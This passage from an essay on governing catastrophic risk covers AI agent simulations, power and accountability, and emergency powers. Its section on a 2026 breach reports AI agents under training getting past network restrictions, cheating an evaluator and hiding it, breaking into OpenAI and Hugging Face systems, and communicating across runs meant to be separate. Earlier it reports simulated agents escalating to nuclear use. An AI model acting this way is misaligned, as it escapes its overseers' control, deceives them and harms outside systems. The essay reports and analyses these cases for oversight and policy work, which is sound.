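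Simulated international crises have produced more alarming results. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight AI agents run imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model chose to give way, even when losing. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly every game, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

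These results are not a reliable forecast of how governments will behave. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison of language models with 20 datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. GovSim also gives every agent the same rights to the resource, while states differ greatly in power. Many tests build each team from copies of one model, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does to keep ability equal. Agents that serve rival owners and run on different models might behave quite differently.

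The simulations are better evidence about the AI agents themselves, since much the same software could advise a fisheries ministry or an army. But an agent may behave differently when it has other instructions or real tools, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. If agents catch all the fish in a simple simulated lake whose rules they know, nobody should trust them with a real fishery, but success in the game would not prove that they were ready for one.

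### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks caused a serious security incident on real systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents acted without a person directing the individual steps. They got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

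The agents also communicated across test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some gave up their own chance of a reward to benefit the group.

The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

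The panel's first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability. But it warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, which might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

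The panel also concluded that the problem for governments is shifting from AI models to AI agents. A failure at one company can spread to others and across borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel therefore suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company management. It reviewed incident reporting, independent scrutiny and other methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but made no recommendations.

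Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject much of this account. They argue that the system did what its developers built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They say the brief makes a failure of corporate oversight look like a technical mystery. They also object to treating the agents' messages as evidence of human-like motives, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and context.

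The panel also blamed poor security and said that the agents' behaviour followed from corporate choices, so the two accounts agree on more than the argument suggests. They differ on whether better security would be enough. Stricter testing should prevent a repeat if careless testing was the main cause, but if training encourages agents to get around restrictions, similar behaviour will return as agents grow more capable, even behind better defences. One incident is not enough to show which account is right, though the panel notes that researchers have observed misaligned goals elsewhere.

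The breach matters for coordination whatever the agents' motives were, because they pooled their efforts across runs that OpenAI intended to be separate. This is close to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. Drexler's principles for avoiding collusion, on which Gaia's designers rely, include giving AI systems few chances to communicate, but the breach shows that agents can create their own. Anyone who uses several AI systems to check one another should therefore test whether the systems are separate.

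### Which roles the evidence supports

The evidence is best for using AI agents as advisers and mediators. A draft agreement has no effect until people accept it, so a bad draft usually does little harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people may stop using their own judgement and simply approve whatever the AI recommends. An official who does this is no longer a second check, because they repeat every mistake the AI makes. Advice can also be correlated. If 30 health ministries ask the same model whether to close their borders, they may all get the same wrong answer at the same time.

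Monitoring is also promising, though less well tested. Automated enforcement reduced collusion in the simulated market, and gatekeepers made simulated traffic safer, but both had much better information than a real monitor would. Ideally, a monitor would run on a different model from the agents it watches. Because no single organisation sees every pattern, monitors in different companies and countries would need to share their findings.

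The results for negotiation are mixed. Delegating to AI agents may help people keep to a plan, but in the larger experiment it made them less likely to hit an exact target. AI agents are therefore better suited to frequent, small deals, such as neighbouring power grids trading spare electricity, where owners can limit what an agent may concede and correct its instructions before the next deal. None of the experiments resembles a negotiation between governments over their security, in which each side hides its priorities and the effects of a single mistake could last for decades.

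AI agents should make final decisions only on brief, reversible steps, such as the pauses that circuit breakers impose. The simulated crises were artificial, but they are still a strong warning against letting agents decide on military escalation. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer knows a model's weaknesses and the user knows its purpose, but nobody between them has a complete picture of the system. A government that left a decision about escalation to an AI agent might therefore be unable to foresee a mistake or explain it afterwards.

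## Who holds power, and who can hold it to account?

When a government cannot explain a decision, the people affected have little chance of challenging it. AI agents may make this problem worse, but it existed before them. Preventing a catastrophe means deciding which dangers matter most, when to act and who should bear the cost. Most of the people who make these decisions for the whole world never stood for election.

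### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small, unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk around its own beliefs. They call these beliefs the "techno-utopian approach" and find them in much of the field's best-known work, including Bostrom's. The approach combines three views. Transhumanists see value in turning humans into more capable beings. Total utilitarians aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, even if that means creating vast numbers of new people. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now.

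Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. Nobody has surveyed the world's population about these beliefs, so they may be more popular than Cremer and Kemp think.

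The beliefs matter because an existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and someone has to define that potential. Bostrom's early work tied it to reaching the highest feasible level of technology. By that standard, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone.

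The arithmetic can also make present lives look unimportant. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still be born if humanity never leaves the Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. A government that accepted this reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice. But the case for preventing extinction can rest on present lives alone, since a 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

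Cremer and Kemp also object to the empirical assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology and that the best hope is to develop safer technologies first. They point out that states largely gave up weather modification as a weapon after a 1976 convention banned it. The example shows that restraint is possible, but changing the weather was never as useful to armies or companies as AI is.

### Emergency powers

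If the danger is extinction, almost any measure can seem proportionate. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to use emergencies to extend their authority and avoid scrutiny. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Earlier, the threat of sudden nuclear war had led the country to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

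Emergency powers may not save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This correlation may arise because badly run governments both rely on such powers and protect people poorly, but it is still a reason to ask for evidence before granting emergency powers.

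Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate how likely extinction is from how bad it would be, and to state their assumptions openly. They also want risk assessments to include the harm a response might do. Most importantly, they want groups of ordinary citizens to deliberate on the field's recommendations before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes and that voters are unlikely to accept a large risk to their own lives. However, voters can only restrain risks that they know about and can vote on. Democracies prevent famines and tend to avoid some wars, but the United States was a democracy when it gave one person control of its nuclear arsenal.

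When Cremer and Kemp released the first version of their paper in December 2021, readers in the field complained that it covered too many topics and didn't argue its claims fully enough. It did not explain how an assembly of living people would represent future generations, who cannot vote and would never exist if humanity died out. Other readers thought it unfair to Bostrom, whose argument for mass surveillance is only conditional. Cremer replied that what matters is how readers interpret Bostrom's work, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. The paper goes too far in calling surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but a government that wants more surveillance could still quote him selectively.

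Cremer also said that senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending the field's funders. People at several of those funders replied publicly that they would not penalise such criticism, and some offered to pay for more of it. That was a good response, but researchers still rely on the goodwill of a few donors. One of them, Open Philanthropy, had by then given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

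### Hidden power in a system with many centres

Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that dividing authority among many institutions can hide who is in control, although it might seem to prevent any single group from imposing its views. They distinguish the formal power to make rules from the "pragmatic" power of those who carry them out and the "framing" power of those who define the problem. A study of the formal rules alone will therefore miss much of how power is used.

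Their examples include REDD+, a UN-backed scheme that rewards developing countries for protecting forests. Officially, governments negotiate the rules under the UN climate convention, with safeguards for indigenous communities, but the World Bank, a UN programme and campaign groups based in Washington, Geneva and London set further objectives and decided where much of the money went. National governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" then evaded the safeguards. Many forest communities had no secure title to their land, so outsiders could claim the right to sell the carbon it stored.

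A community that lost out would have struggled to find anyone to hold responsible. The UN body could blame the national government, which could blame local officials or a private developer. Powerful states in such systems can also move an issue to a forum that favors them, as rich countries did with intellectual property.

Some local campaigners used REDD+ to their own advantage and won more secure land rights for indigenous groups, so weaker groups can gain from having several places to apply pressure. Morrison and colleagues chose their cases as illustrations and do not show that a central body would have treated forest communities better. Such a body would still have needed local officials, who could also have bent its rules. The case is better evidence that safeguards need someone to enforce them on behalf of the people they protect.

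### When institutions no longer need people

Even weak groups usually have some influence because governments and companies need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this influence even if no AI system rebels or seeks power.

They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is a by-product of institutions needing them. A state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has reason to educate them, and a ruler who depends on soldiers has to avoid orders they would refuse. If AI systems do the work, fund the state and staff its security forces, elections may continue, but rulers will lose little by ignoring the results.

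Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 per cent of a government's income. A general strike by half of all workers would cut that income by 40 per cent, and the government would have to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 5 per cent, the same strike would cut the government's income by 2.5 per cent.

Competition would push companies and states to replace human decision-makers with AI. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officers in command may fear a faster rival. People could lose influence even if each replacement were reasonable and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another, because companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on lobbying and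 advertising.

Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income, may leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use and urges governments to do so while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense, but such a tax would also help governments do without taxes on wages.

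Both papers compare this future to states funded by oil. *Position: Token Taxes* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide extensive benefits but allow little political opposition. That fits the argument about power better than the argument about poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in how the state earns its money. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

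Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios put up little resistance as they move towards catastrophe. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse the decline, such as mass movements and political conflict. This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment is the natural result of present trends. It is less reassuring about the outcome, since Jedlička himself thinks the conflict could be severe. Resistance would also have to come while strikes and protests still had some effect.

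Other critics think the more likely danger is that a few people gain enormous power. They argue that if AI systems obey their owners, shareholders and rulers should be able to keep the profits and direct the machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people would fare about the same whether a few owners kept control or all of them lost it, but the critics' scenario is easier to picture because Kulveit and colleagues do not show step by step how that loss would happen.

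Disempowerment would also have to last to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that it is permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining their influence. Governments could therefore try to keep changes reversible, for example by training enough officials to run essential services without AI. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many important company decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process, and that countries which hold back may lose ground to others.

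### Who is in the room?

Few people currently shape policy on catastrophic risk. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 of them between late 2019 and 2020. The interviewees worked on AI or biotechnology for the British government, the US Congress, the UN, the European Commission, companies or campaign groups. Nathan and Hyams found them through trusted contacts and then through those people's contacts. This method reached senior officials but did not produce a representative sample.

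Most interviewees doubted that existing institutions could cope. Early in 2020, a UN health-security specialist said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Interviewees blamed short budgets, elections, rivalry between states and lack of time. They were more hopeful about what individuals could do, especially by choosing the right words before political positions had hardened.

One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, and the change sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member neither understood nor cared about the subject. Nathan and Hyams treat such influence as an opportunity, but it is also an example of what worries Cremer and Kemp, since neither the voters nor, apparently, their representative had considered the change. The money may have been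 well spent, but a lobbyist with worse aims could have used the same method.

The interviewees' ideas for reform mostly concerned scientists, companies and funders. The interviewees did not mention new public bodies such as commissioners for future generations, though researchers often propose them. Some criticised officials for deferring too much to technical experts. A European Commission official said that exercises in imagining the future could reveal the values behind a technical recommendation, and that politicians were then more willing to decide for themselves.

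Values also affect the choice of thresholds, such as Fisher and Sandberg's test of trillions of dollars in damage. Losing a tenth of a year's output would cost the United States about $3 trillion but the whole of Africa only about $0.3 trillion, although Africa has more than four times as many people. The money test would therefore count the American loss and ignore the African one. Their alternative test, the number of people harmed, largely corrects this bias, but a model that reported only financial losses would not correct it.

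Poorer countries have much to gain from better coordination. They can seldom prevent a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI accident that starts elsewhere, and they have less money to recover from one. A common fund can also pay for changes they could not afford, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. But rich countries may not keep promises to help in an emergency. The UN specialist told Nathan and Hyams that when Britain or the United States makes a scarce product, "their first obligation is clearly their own citizens". A country that shares samples of a dangerous virus therefore wants a firm right to some of the resulting vaccines.

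New rules can also preserve the advantage of those who wrote them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would lead the council. A country with few chips might reasonably join, since it could not win an AI race. But it would need a vote on any changes to the treaty's limits, because otherwise the two leaders could relax them for themselves and keep them for everyone else.

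### Comparing the five proposals

The five coordination proposals differ in who would hold power and who could check it. Their designers leave many details open, so several entries in this comparison are inferences from how each system would work.

| Proposal | Who sets the rules? | Who can contest a decision? | Who can halt the system? | Who pays for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping institutions | Member states, separately in each body | Members, and citizens through their governments | Nobody; each body can stop only its own work | Mostly the people harmed |
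| Central authority | The leading states | Members, if the treaty creates a court | The authority itself | The people harmed, unless the treaty provides compensation |
| Adaptive governance | Whoever chooses the triggers | Depends on the institution using it | The agency running the plan | Taxpayers and the people harmed |
| Shared world models | Modellers and the network's designers | Anyone able to publish a rival model | Nobody; users can only stop relying on it | Users and the people their decisions affect |
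| Rules for AI agents | Market operators and registries | Agents' owners, through a dispute process | Each operator, in its own market | Owners, up to their bonds and insurance, then the people harmed |

A central authority could stop a dangerous activity fastest, but it would be the hardest to restrain if it went wrong. Overlapping institutions give objectors many places to complain, though often none of them has the power to act. Adaptive governance has the strengths and faults of whoever uses it. Londoners who dislike a decision about their flood defences can go to court or vote for another government, but nobody could do either about a trigger set for the whole world.

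The people most affected by a decision often cannot contest it. A village could in theory dispute an estimate of how much carbon its forest stores by publishing its own model, but it would need data and a statistician. In a market where AI agents buy medicine for hospitals, the hospitals could appeal against a limit on their orders, but patients could not. Whoever controls the registry of agents would have particular power, because an agent without a registered identity could not trade.

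Compensation is the weakest part of all five. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a partial solution in which each AI agent acts through a special kind of company with a human owner. Victims would then have someone to sue and assets to claim. But a company with little money could still cause enormous damage, so the law would also need to require insurance. No insurer could cover a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to pay or to claim. For the gravest risks, people therefore need a way to challenge a decision before anyone acts on it.

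### Citizens' assemblies and published models

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp point to assemblies on climate change that proposed far-reaching measures, including laws against the mass destruction of nature. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deal with a difficult long-term risk, but weaker evidence that governments will listen to them.

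In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government dropped or weakened many. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a way to spot this problem in advance, with a framework that grades democratic processes on, among other things, whether an authority has committed itself to the result and whether it can technically and legally bind itself. Macron had made a public commitment, but nothing bound parliament to honour it.

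A world assembly would also have to choose between representing people and representing countries. If organisers drew 100 members at random from the world's population, about 35 would come from India and China and four from the United States. A country of ten million people would have no member almost nine times out of ten. Reserving seats for small countries would help them, but would give their citizens more weight than everyone else's. Any such assembly would be too slow for an emergency, but it could be more useful beforehand, for example in deciding which freedoms a government may restrict in a pandemic and for how long.

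Publishing models lets outsiders check the assumptions behind a decision. When the code for an influential British model of COVID-19 was released in spring 2020, other researchers could reproduce its results and test how much they depended on uncertain inputs, but Britain had already been in lockdown for weeks. Models used for emergencies should therefore be open to inspection before an emergency begins. Publishing some models in full would be dangerous, such as a model of how to make a virus spread better. In those cases, independent reviewers with security clearance could examine them and publish their conclusions.

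### Limits on emergency powers

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Patriot Act had such clauses for 16 of its surveillance powers. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress did not end this until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The clauses forced Congress to vote, but the votes changed little while the public did not know what the government was doing. An expiry date therefore works best with a published account of how officials have used the power.

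Expiry dates can be dangerous in a treaty. If limits on advanced AI lapsed every five years unless renewed, each great power could demand concessions for renewing them, and developers could prepare to race as the date approached. It would be safer to let exceptional powers expire, such as the power to search homes or detain researchers, and to continue routine inspections until members voted to end them.

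Separating monitoring from enforcement gives the people who report violations less reason to exaggerate them, because they do not decide the punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly this way. Its inspectors report to the agency, and its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council. In March 2003 the agency said it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. The agency's independent monitoring gave the world a more accurate account of the danger, but could not restrain states determined to act without the Council's approval.

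Separation also slows the response, which is a serious drawback when dangers move fast. For that reason, Fisher and Sandberg want monitoring and action to be closely integrated. A compromise would let the monitor impose a short pause and require a different body to approve anything longer. Pierucci and colleagues' design for AI markets gives the two tasks to separate programs, but this offers little protection if the same company runs both. The approving body would need its own staff and budget, and the power to compensate anyone harmed by a mistaken pause.
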